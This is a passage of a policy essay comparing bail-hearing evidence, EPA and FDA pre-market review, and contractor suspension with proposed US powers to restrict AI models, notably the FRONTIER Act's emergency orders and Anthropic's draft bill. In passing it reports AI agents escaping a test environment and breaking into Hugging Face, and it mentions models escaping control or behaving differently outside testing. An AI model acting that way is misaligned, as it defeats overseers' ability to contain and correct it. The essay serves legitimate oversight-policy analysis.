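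At Fagan's detention hearing on June 16, prosecutors described the strength of their evidence by proffer. The judge, Keri Holleb Hotaling, found the still photograph they gave her unclear and insisted on watching video of the robbery. She then ordered Fagan detained. The hearing ended at about 4:00 p.m. At 4:22, the prosecutor received another video, which showed the shooting of Edwards and appeared to conflict with the affidavit.

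The next day prosecutors moved to drop the charges against all three men, and Hotaling ordered Fagan and Toney released. At a hearing on June 18 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 2026), Fagan's lawyer argued that the new video proved agents had misidentified Edwards in the robbery footage, which made their identification of Fagan doubtful too. Prosecutors conceded neither point and said Fagan's face was visible in the robbery video. Hotaling dismissed the charges but left prosecutors free to file them again. She said she was worried that she "cannot rely on the information that is provided to me."

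The case against Fagan has not been proven false. But the government had asked a judge to jail him without checking an important recording, which one of its senior lawyers had known about for four days. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois' *Government's Opening Brief on Sanctions Hearing and Request for Continuance* (2026), an ATF official had mentioned the video to that lawyer on June 12 because Chicago's police oversight agency was about to publish it. The lawyer assumed the prosecutors on the case already had it. The office says everyone acted in good faith.

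Hotaling responded by ordering the FBI agent to testify in person at a hearing on possible sanctions, and later extended the order to every agent who had given him information. The office objected that she had no authority to hold such a hearing and that, if she held one anyway, only the FBI agent should testify.

### Sworn statements that failed

Like the Fagan affidavit, the accounts in a group of 2025 Chicago cases were sworn. On September 27, federal agents arrested five people at a protest outside an immigration detention facility in Broadview, a Chicago suburb. Gabriel Fuentes, the magistrate judge in all five cases, was unusually careful. He had each agent who signed an affidavit swear that video of the encounter existed, that the agent had watched it, and that it supported the written account.

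By November 20, prosecutors had dropped all five cases. Fuentes (2025), in *United States of America v. Dana Briggs*, sets out what happened:

- Prosecutors dropped one case after they watched more body-camera footage.
- They dropped the cases against two people after a grand jury refused to indict them.
- They dropped another because of the defendant's medical or mental condition.
- They reduced the charge against Dana Briggs to a misdemeanor, then dropped it the day after the defense listed a Border Patrol commander, Gregory Bovino, as a possible witness.

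In at least three of the five cases, evidence that had satisfied the judge failed to persuade either grand jurors or the prosecutors themselves. These outcomes don't prove that all five affidavits were false, and the medical dismissal isn't evidence about the facts either way. Fuentes called it "a sobering event for a magistrate judge" to have found probable cause in cases that a grand jury then rejected. Three of the five people spent about two days in custody, and the other two, whose cases went to detention hearings, spent four or five.

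Another magistrate judge, Heather McShain, was stricter about a related claim, an agent's sworn statement that Cole Sheridan had pushed Border Patrol officers at a protest that October. According to Talking Points Memo's *The 'Domestic Terrorists' Who Weren't*, the only evidence of physical contact was a secondhand statement from Bovino, who had not worn a body camera. McShain found no probable cause for the assault part of the charge, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Talking Points Memo's *Feds Drop Case Against Man Accused of Injuring Greg Bovino's Groin* reports that in several similar cases, judges were surprised to find that video did not support what agents had sworn.

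Live testimony exposed a weak claim in the 2025 case of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the Trump administration had publicly called a member of the gang MS-13. Prosecutors called an agent to testify in support of detaining him before trial. After hearing the evidence, the magistrate judge found the proof of gang membership "simply insufficient," Lawfare reported. A second judge wrote that the evidence may at times have undermined the claim.

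An oath did little to prevent the errors in Chicago. They were discovered when someone looked at evidence that did not depend on the original account, usually video, or when people with no stake in the case had to judge it. An agent who believes a colleague's mistaken account can honestly swear to it. A reviewer of an AI developer's unsworn statement should probably worry less about the missing oath than about whether anyone outside the team that wrote the statement has seen the test records.

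We can't estimate an error rate from these cases. Most of the Chicago cases arose from a single immigration operation, and Fuentes thought such a run of failed prosecutions might be unprecedented in his district. The cases also include only errors that were discovered, and similar ones could have gone unnoticed when no camera was running or nobody asked for the footage.

### False facts and failed predictions

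A detention order depends on claims about what happened and a prediction of what the defendant will do. The dispute in the Fagan case was about what had happened. A judge who tests whether a proffer is reliable can catch some factual errors by asking who watched the video, whether other recordings exist, and who has them. But the evidence has to reach the judge in time, and Fagan's judge missed it by less than half an hour.

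A judge can verify every conviction on a defendant's record and still be wrong about what the defendant will do, and a reliability test can do little to prevent that kind of error. Moore and colleagues tested several rules for predicting danger from official records, which are usually accurate. Among 970 released defendants with at least three earlier convictions for violent crimes, only 8 percent faced a new violent charge before trial, and 77 percent faced no new charge. A widely used risk score did somewhat better, but 71 percent of the 453 people with its highest score for new crime and a warning flag for violence also faced no new charge.

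Some harms may be easier to predict than others. Moore and colleagues cite a computer model designed to forecast domestic abuse. Only about one in five of the people it flagged were rearrested for domestic abuse.

The same division applies to an AI developer's claims. A reviewer may be able to confirm that a model broke into a test network, but that would not confirm a prediction that criminals would use the model to shut down hospitals. There is also much less evidence for such predictions than there was for those in New Mexico, where researchers could follow thousands of people. There are far fewer AI models, and a new one may be able to do things that no earlier model could.

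Releasing a model to a small group first would provide some evidence, but that evidence would be biased like the New Mexico data. Developers probably won't approve early access for the people most likely to misuse the model, just as judges probably didn't release the most dangerous defendants.

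## Regulators that restrict products on the maker's own data

A bail judge who hears too little evidence of danger must release the defendant, unless there is another ground for detention. But if a company has not supplied enough information to judge the risk of its product, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can restrict a new chemical, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a drug trial. Both agencies depend heavily on what the company tells them, so they resemble a pre-deployment reviewer more than a bail judge does.

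The government can also suspend its contractors, but usually on evidence of misconduct that they didn't volunteer. The legal test for suspension is "adequate evidence," a phrase that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, borrows for emergency orders on AI models.

### New chemicals

Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. The notice must describe the chemical, its uses, the amount the company expects to make, and how many people will be exposed to it. The company must also hand over any information it has or controls about the chemical's effects on health or the environment, and describe any other such information that it knows of or could reasonably find. On the EPA's form, a company official certifies that the notice is complete and truthful.

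This duty covers only information that already exists. A company can submit a notice without running any toxicity tests unless a separate EPA rule or order requires them, so even an honest and complete notice may contain almost no information about the danger.

The EPA must make a formal finding on every notice. If it finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, production can start at once. It must restrict the chemical if it finds that the chemical presents or may present such a risk, or that large-scale production will bring substantial exposure. If the available information is "insufficient to permit a reasoned evaluation" of the chemical's effects, the EPA must also issue an order that bans or limits the chemical as far as necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk, without considering cost. The order can let production begin under limits while the company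 gathers the missing information.

The law used to make it hard to regulate chemicals already on the market when information about them was missing. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* explains that the EPA had to find that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk before it could order tests, and that this finding often required the data the agency was trying to obtain. A reviewer who had to show that an AI model was dangerous before asking for a test would face the same problem. Another section of the U.S. Code now allows the EPA to order new testing when it needs the results to review a notice.

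Before Congress amended the law in 2016, the EPA made a formal finding on only about a fifth of new chemicals and let the rest go to market. The EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* shows the outcomes of notices the agency finished reviewing between June 2016 and April 2025.

| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
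| Barred, in some cases only until more information arrived | 23 | 1% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 466 | 21% |
| Total | 2,267 | |

The EPA restricted far more chemicals than it barred, and a federal appeals court later threw out nine of the 23 orders in the barred group. The restricted group combines several kinds of finding, so the table doesn't show how often missing information was the only reason for a restriction. It also doesn't give reasons for the withdrawals, some of which may have come from companies that expected a restriction.

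Restriction has since become the usual result. By mid-2026, the EPA had found only 13 products that year unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). The EPA found that every other product it finished reviewing might present such a risk. A finding that applies to nearly every product does little to help distinguish the dangerous ones from the rest.

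The program is also slow. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, repeats an earlier finding that the EPA typically met the 90-day deadline less than 10 percent of the time. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell, summarizing GAO's work on 1,163 reviews from 2017 to 2022, reports that at least 53 percent took more than 180 days, the most the law allows even with extensions. When the EPA misses a deadline, it refunds the company's fee but still has to make a finding, and the company has to wait for it. As of June 2026, Beveridge & Diamond counted 571 pending submissions. A similar queue for AI models could keep a model off the market until newer ones had replaced it, even if no one had found a problem.

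Companies can avoid the full review by applying for an exemption, most often for chemicals made in quantities of 10,000 kilograms a year or less. The EPA granted 1,966 of the 2,499 exemption applications it completed over the same period, sometimes only after the applicant accepted extra limits. The low-volume exemption is the nearest equivalent in chemical law to releasing a model to a small group. But restricting a model to a few users limits its effects less than restricting a chemical's volume does, because a few people can do a great deal with an AI model.

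### Drug trials

The sponsor of a new drug, usually a company or a research institution, must send the FDA an application before testing the drug on people. The agency has 30 days to review it. If the FDA does nothing, the trial may go ahead, which is the reverse of the rule for chemicals.

The FDA's regulations, published in the eCFR, require much more than the chemical law does. The sponsor must provide animal or laboratory studies adequate to support its conclusion that the trial is reasonably safe, with a full table of data for each toxicology study meant mainly to support safety. It must also explain how it makes the drug, report any earlier use in people, and set out a plan for each trial, including the estimated number of patients.

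The application must name the people who evaluated the animal and laboratory studies, give their qualifications, and state where the FDA can inspect the records. A careful judge asks a prosecutor for much the same things. With little extra work, an AI reviewer could ask a developer to name its testers and say where its test logs are kept.

The sponsor signs the application but does not swear to it. FDA's *Investigational New Drug Application* (2018) warns that a willfully false statement is a crime under Section 1001 of the federal criminal code. That section applies to federal agencies generally, so it would probably also cover a developer's unsworn statement to a federal AI reviewer. It might not cover a statement to a private evaluator, and it certainly would not cover an honest mistake.

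The FDA can stop a trial by imposing a clinical hold, an order to delay a proposed study or suspend one that has started. For the earliest trials in people, known as Phase 1, the grounds in the eCFR include the following:

- participants face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
- the researchers are not qualified to run the trial;
- the brochure describing the drug to researchers is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete;
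- the application lacks enough of the required information to assess the risks to participants.

For later trials, the FDA may also object that the design clearly cannot meet the study's goals. The regulation sets no standard of proof for any of these findings.

Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA must try to settle the problem with the sponsor before imposing a hold. The FDA division that reviews biological products, such as vaccines and gene therapies, allows its staff to skip that discussion if they cannot reach the sponsor. The agency can give the order by telephone with a brief reason, but must send the sponsor a written explanation within 30 days. Once the sponsor has answered every issue and asked for the hold to end, the FDA has 30 days to respond. Even if the agency misses that deadline, the sponsor must wait until it lifts the hold.

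In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's main drug center received 1,410 initial applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9 percent, on hold within the first 30 days. The most common reasons concerned the drug's chemistry and manufacture. More than half of the held applications became active within a year.

Rates for biological products have varied much more. The share of applications on hold fell from 26 percent in fiscal 2021 to 8.4 percent by the third quarter of fiscal 2024, according to an FDA official cited in *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024), published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The official credited earlier meetings with sponsors, better staff training and new procedures for imposing holds. Inside Health Policy reports that a study by current and former FDA officials also credits a pilot program with reducing holds on gene therapies.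 If meeting sponsors earlier can prevent so many holds, many of them probably involved gaps that sponsors could fill, and a hold is weak evidence that a drug is dangerous.

The FDA also shows that a 30-day review can work on a large scale. Its drug center received 1,960 new applications in 2025, according to FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*. But each approval to proceed covers only a limited trial, in which researchers choose the participants and watch for side effects. Selling the drug to the public requires a separate, much longer review. The AI equivalent is therefore early access for a few monitored users. Releasing a model to everyone because a reviewer had not objected within 30 days would be much riskier.

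### What "adequate evidence" means

Federal agencies can stop awarding contracts to a company while they investigate it for fraud, bribery or another serious offense. They can do this without an application from the company or a prior review period. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *9.407-1 General*, the official in charge needs adequate evidence and must decide that immediate action is necessary to protect the government's interest.

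The regulation defines adequate evidence as information sufficient to support a reasonable belief that a particular act or omission has occurred. Officials should consider how much information they have, how credible it is, whether anything corroborates the important allegations, and what they can reasonably infer. They should also examine basic documents such as contracts and inspection reports. An indictment is adequate evidence by itself. Even then, officials may decline to suspend, for example because the company has already dealt with the problem. A suspension normally covers the whole company and applies throughout the executive branch, although officials can limit it to particular divisions or products.

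The military's purchasing rules already used the phrase "adequate evidence" when the D.C. Circuit compared that standard with probable cause in *Horne Brothers, Inc. v. Laird* (1972). The Defense Department had suspended Horne Brothers in December 1971, and about three weeks later the Navy rejected the company's bid to repair the U.S.S. Francis Marion. The rules allowed a suspension to last eighteen months or more without giving the company a chance to answer the evidence.

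The judges likened adequate evidence to the probable cause that police need for an arrest or a search warrant. Such evidence can be less than a trial would require, they wrote, "but it must be more than uncorroborated suspicion or accusation." The judges allowed the government to suspend a company for up to a month without a hearing. After that, it usually had to disclose at least some of the charges and let the company rebut them.

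The D.C. Circuit compared the first month of a suspension to a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue after hearing only one side. It compared a longer suspension to a preliminary injunction, which requires notice to the other side, and held that the government could then no longer decide alone whether its evidence was adequate. The court allowed an exception where a hearing would harm national security or a criminal prosecution, but a senior official would have to formally determine that it would, and a judge could inspect the evidence in private. Horne lost its claim to the ship contract because the Navy had rejected the bid within the first month. But Horne's suspension had lasted more than five months by the time of the ruling, and the court left the trial judge free to grant it relief on later bids.

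Adequate evidence is therefore close to the *Gerstein* standard and well below clear and convincing evidence. It also applies to a narrower question, whether a company did something in the past. The phrase works well for a claim that a developer hid a failed test, but it is harder to apply to a prediction that a model will cause serious harm, because there is no past act to establish. An AI law that uses the phrase would have to specify what the evidence must show.

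### Acting first and holding the hearing later

The constitutional guarantee of due process usually entitles people to some kind of hearing before the government takes away something important. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the test for exceptions in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing medical reports and a questionnaire he had filled in, and he argued that they owed him a full hearing first. The Court weighed three things:

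- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much further safeguards would help;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost, partly because the decision depended mainly on doctors' reports, which an official can assess on paper more easily than a witness's honesty. He could also collect back payments if he won later. The New Jersey Supreme Court weighed the same factors in *Ingram*.

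A reviewer can likewise check an AI model's test results without questioning anyone, but a developer can't collect back payments for a lost launch. In *Art-Metal-USA, Inc. v. Solomon* (1978), the court treated this kind of harm as irreparable because a contractor that had long sold to the government could not quickly find private buyers.

When the government acts before holding a hearing, it must hold one soon enough to be useful. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York racing officials had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a test found a drug in one of his horses, though he said he was innocent. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed the officials to suspend him before a hearing, since the test gave them good reason to hold him responsible. But state law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterward, and it gave the racing board up to 30 days after a hearing to decide. The Court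 held that this violated due process because he could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on his defense.

Nine years later, in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court accepted a much longer wait. A grand jury had indicted a bank president for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures and supervises banks, and the agency suspended him. The law gave the agency 30 days from his request to hold a hearing and another 60 days to reach a decision. The Court considered the harm from the delay, the government's reason for it, and the chance that the suspension was a mistake, and unanimously upheld the law. It relied heavily on the indictment because an independent body had already found probable cause.

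Under these rulings, a two-week restriction on an AI model would need a hearing within days, or the developer would be in the trainer's position. A government could more easily justify a longer wait if someone independent had already confirmed the evidence. A developer's own admission leaves less reason to doubt the facts. But the developer may still dispute that those facts make the model dangerous, and nobody independent has considered that question.

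The trainer had a license, the banker had a job, and Eldridge was receiving benefits. A developer that has not yet launched its model has a weaker existing interest to protect, so a court might require fewer protections before a launch than after one. The developer would probably reply that it owns the model and, unlike the trainer, needs no license to use it.

### Which regime suits a developer's claims

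Of the three regimes, the drug rules are the best model for handling a developer's claims, and a better one than bail law. A drug sponsor, like an AI developer, wants permission to go ahead and holds most of the evidence. The FDA can impose a hold because the sponsor's account leaves too much out, without having to prove the account false or even disbelieve it.

This largely solves the problem in *Martir*, where a vague account succeeded because nobody challenged it. Under the drug rules, a vague account counts against the party that gives it. Under a similar rule, a developer that reported only that its model "performed acceptably" on tests for biological weapons would give the reviewer a reason to hold the release.

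It would be wrong to detain a person on the same basis. People are entitled to liberty without proving that they are harmless, and no defendant could prove future good behavior. A company can usually run another study, and it loses time and money while it does. This argument for restricting products is weaker when a small developer can't afford the study or users urgently need the product.

Chemical law has two useful features. The EPA must make a finding in every case, so a product can't reach the market just because the agency was too busy to review it. The agency can also limit a product while testing continues, instead of choosing between a ban and full release. An AI reviewer would need either enough staff to avoid the EPA's delays or a rule that lets a limited release begin if the reviewer misses its deadline.

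Contractor suspension is a poor way to judge a model, but it could be appropriate for a developer that lied to a reviewer or concealed an incident. The evidence would concern a past act, and much of it would be in documents. Even then, suspending the whole company could harm customers who depend on its other products.

Both product regimes are vulnerable when a company withholds data. Under the eCFR rules, the FDA can move to terminate an application that contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits required material information. The FDA's draft guidance *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2002) also describes using holds when a researcher has submitted false information. These penalties may deter some people, but the agency can apply them only after someone discovers the problem. The chemical law has a further weakness, because a company that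 never runs a test has no bad result to disclose. An AI rule that required only existing results would reward developers for not looking for dangerous abilities. The FDA reduces that incentive by requiring safety studies before a trial can start.

Companies may also become less candid if every admission leads to a restriction. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, a drug's sponsor can report a side effect without admitting that the drug caused it. A similar rule for AI would let a developer promptly report a worrying test result without conceding legal fault, although the result could still delay the model's release.

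The hardest problem is that some necessary tests do not exist yet. The FDA can demand toxicology data because scientists have established ways to produce it and the agency has laboratory standards. For some AI risks, such as a model behaving differently outside testing, experts don't agree on what result would be reassuring. A reviewer could then call the information insufficient indefinitely, and the developer would have no way to end the restriction. The FDA's practice of identifying the deficiency offers a partial safeguard. If a reviewer can name the missing test, the restriction can last until the developer supplies the result. If nobody can name one, the reviewer should have to give another reason for the restriction and set an expiry date, with the option to renew.

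## Who can restrict an AI model quickly, and on what showing

Congress has authorized the EPA to restrict chemicals and the FDA to stop drug trials, but as of December 2026 it had passed no equivalent law for AI models. Two proposals would create one, and they differ mainly over who decides. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model immediately and defend the decision afterward. A draft bill by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, would require the Commerce Department to convince a federal judge first.

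State AI laws mostly concern disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from the think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, which explain how they test for and respond to severe risks. California, New York and Illinois have laws of this kind. A reviewer can learn from a published framework what a developer promised to do, but the framework doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release.

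The table compares the main ways to restrict a model quickly, along with the voluntary arrangements that operate in the meantime.

| Measure and status | Who decides | On what showing | Notice | How long | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | European Commission | A restriction is "necessary and appropriate" | Talks with the developer may come first | No fixed limit | EU courts |
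| FRONTIER Act, provisional order (bill) | Commerce Secretary | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Required unless the risk is too imminent | Up to 45 days | The Secretary, at a hearing |
| FRONTIER Act, final order (bill) | Commerce Secretary | Written finding of the same risk | A provisional order comes first | 90 days, renewable | Federal court in Washington, D.C. |
| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | Federal judge | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce petitions the court | As the judge orders | A judge decides from the start |
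| California report (recommendation) | The state | "Credible reason" | Takes effect at once | In force pending court review | A court |
| June 2026 executive order (no power to block) | The developer | None | Government gets 30 days' early access | No restriction | Nobody |
| Testing agreements and White House Accord (voluntary) | The developer | None | As agreed | As the developer chooses | Nobody |

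### How an emergency order would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Section 8 would let the Secretary restrict such a model if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given someone help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

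The bill defines "imminent" risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," so a present risk can qualify even if the harm is far off. A model that could already help someone build a biological weapon arguably qualifies on the day its training ends, even if nobody is planning an attack. A court might read the phrase more strictly and require that a disaster be close. The difference matters to a reviewer because tests can measure what a model is able to do, but not when somebody will misuse it.

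An order could stop the developer from releasing the model, training it further, or using it internally. It could instead limit the model to certain users or purposes, or allow access only while specified safeguards are in place. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, unless it exempts them.

The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination that the risk exists, without preparing a technical assessment. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official, but can overrule them. The order must describe the circumstances that create the risk "with reasonable particularity" and state what would end the restriction. Developers would normally get notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the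 risk is too imminent to wait.

Section 8 doesn't require corroboration, so the Secretary could apparently issue a provisional order on a developer's own unsworn statement. The bill would generate many such statements. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan), developers must report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks before or when they deploy it. The bill has no waiting period like the FDA's 30 days or the EPA's 90, so a developer could publish the report on launch day, too late for a pre-deployment review.

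An earlier warning is most likely to come from an outside evaluator. The bill would require only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. If the evaluator determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. Section 8 also applies to smaller developers, but the Secretary would have fewer ways of learning about their models in time.

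### Forty-five days

If the Secretary served a provisional order on March 1, the process could run as follows:

- The developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing.
- If the developer asks on the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by April 10.
- The provisional order lapses on April 15 unless a final order has already replaced it.
- A final order issued on April 15 lasts until July 14, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time.

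Requesting a hearing sooner helps the developer, because the provisional order must end within seven days of the hearing decision. A request on March 2 would lead to a decision by April 1 and end the order by April 8.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence supports the order," a standard borrowed from the rules for suspending government contractors. The Secretary must also give the developer all the information behind the order. Hector Acevedo's lawyers received less, because the government refused to name its witnesses against him. But the bill's definitions don't explain "adequate evidence" or specify what the evidence has to prove. A developer's test log might be adequate evidence that a model broke into a test network but poor evidence that a catastrophe is impending. The Secretary has to meet this standard only if the developer asks for a hearing.

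The Secretary also decides the outcome of the hearing, although another officer may conduct it. The official who restricted the model would therefore judge whether the restriction was justified. In *Gerstein*, the Supreme Court rejected a similar arrangement for people under arrest.

Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on a claim that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. That exception clearly covers a challenge to the law itself, but it is less clear whether it covers a complaint that the Secretary used a valid law unfairly against one company. If the provisional order lapses without a final one, a judge may never rule on whether the evidence was good enough. The Secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but the first could be enough to ruin a launch.

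A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis. It also requires a technical assessment, but only if the Secretary has published methods that bear on the question, so a Secretary who wants more discretion has a reason not to publish any. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that test, judges ask whether the official's decision was reasonable, even if they would have decided differently.

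Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. A developer could ask the Secretary to lift an order at any time, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days, but the Secretary would have to publish only the final ones.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials now improvise, as in June 2026, when they used export-control letters to restrict two Anthropic models. The clause might not end this practice, because an official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, could argue that section 8 didn't apply.

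### Support for the FRONTIER Act and its weak points

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors. They argue in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) that it would protect the public from catastrophic risk and give developers one national standard in place of differing state rules. Scott Franklin, a Florida cosponsor, said it focuses on only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. That fairly describes the bill's heaviest duties, which depend on a company's size, but Section 8 applies to anyone who has trained a large enough model, whatever their revenue.

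Another cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, called the bill "not perfect" and only a first step. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that by August he was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containment, which means keeping a model inside the systems where its developer runs it. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An order that only blocked a model's release would not have prevented this, which is a strong argument for section 8's power over internal use.

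*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong essay, criticizes how the bill provides for the officials who would run the system. The Under Secretary's post appears in the list of definitions, with a clause saying the Secretary shall fill it. The sponsors' summary mentions no budget or staff for the office. A delay at the EPA keeps a chemical off the market, but an AI developer could release its model while a short-staffed Commerce Department was still reading the evaluator's referral.

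The bill also lacks a severability clause, which would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part. Courts often keep the rest in force without one. The omission could still matter because section 8 would probably face an early constitutional challenge, the only kind a developer can bring right away against a provisional order. If section 8 were struck down and everything else stayed in force, the federal government would have no emergency power, but the bill would still prevent states from adding certain safety rules.

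In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That month Semafor reported that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a separate bill, which had a better chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats," which may be a narrower subject than the FRONTIER Act's. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats did well in the November midterm elections, and the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that Congress will question AI companies more closely in the coming year.

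### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on October 16, 2026, and the company confirmed that it had pitched the text to lawmakers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). No member of Congress had introduced it. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

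Those thresholds are close to the FRONTIER Act's, and both resemble California's existing law. The two proposals therefore define a catastrophe in largely the same way but differ on procedure. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department must petition a federal court. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington, D.C., would make the decision.

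*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes how demanding that procedure would be. The department must make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and must consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since it is the reason for the petition, but the developer's lawyers could point out that the statute mentions only the harm of blocking the model.

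Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, the same deadline as in the FRONTIER Act. The developer could pay them, as long as the amount didn't depend on their findings. But the draft doesn't require a license or set standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. If he is right, developers would choose undemanding evaluators, who would also be the people best placed to warn the government.

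The draft is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic proposed in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that month that the most capable models should undergo rigorous testing and that releases should be "blocked or reversed" if they fell short of high safety standards. His essay, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for regulatory authority "with teeth." Under the June proposal, failing to meet the standard would have been enough to stop a model, much as an incomplete application can stop a drug trial, whereas the October draft would put the burden of proof on the government, as bail law does.

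Hashim nonetheless thinks the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the risks of using AI to automate AI research. He and Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing group, think the draft is too rigid. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, and federal law would override many state laws.

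Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply. Cimino wrote that halting a model is a serious power that officials could abuse, so the government should have to meet a meaningful standard in court. He also accepted that too strict a standard would leave the power unused in a real emergency. Anthropic promised to rewrite the sections on state law and said it was open to discussing the rest.

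### An agency or a judge?

Anthropic has reason to fear an official with this power. When it published its proposals in June, it was fighting the Pentagon in court over its blacklisting as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The Commerce Secretary is a political appointee, and under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary who disliked a company could hold up its new model for 45 days on thin evidence and let the order lapse before a court could examine it. The threat of an order alone might make a company do what an administration wanted on an unrelated matter.

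Mowshowitz, who writes widely read commentary on AI, takes that danger seriously but still thinks the government must be able to restrict a model first and argue about it later, because some mistakes with advanced AI can't be undone. Without an interim order, a developer could publish a model's weights while the judge was still reading the petition, and a later ruling couldn't undo the release.

Cimino compared the draft to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Under the workplace safety law, the Labor Secretary must go to court, but the judge can issue an order lasting up to five days without first hearing from the employer. Mowshowitz considers this a version of acting first with a "fig leaf." The comparison supports Anthropic's view that a judge should decide, but it also shows that a judge can decide before the other side responds. A bill that gave the Commerce Department the same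 kind of emergency order would address much of Mowshowitz's objection.

A federal judge also has no laboratory to test the model and would have to rely on each side's experts. The developer's experts will almost always know the model better, so telling the judge not to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluator, though it seems neutral, would usually favor the developer. A judge would, however, have no stake in the original order, which is an advantage over the Secretary.

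Under bail law, the police can arrest someone first, but a judge must usually review the arrest within 48 hours. The FRONTIER Act allows an immediate restriction without prompt review by a judge, while Anthropic's draft provides for a judge but no immediate restriction. A sounder rule would let the Secretary restrict a model immediately and require a judge to confirm the restriction within days, on evidence that the developer has seen. The government could then act quickly, and a Secretary with a weak case would have to defend it before the launch date passed.

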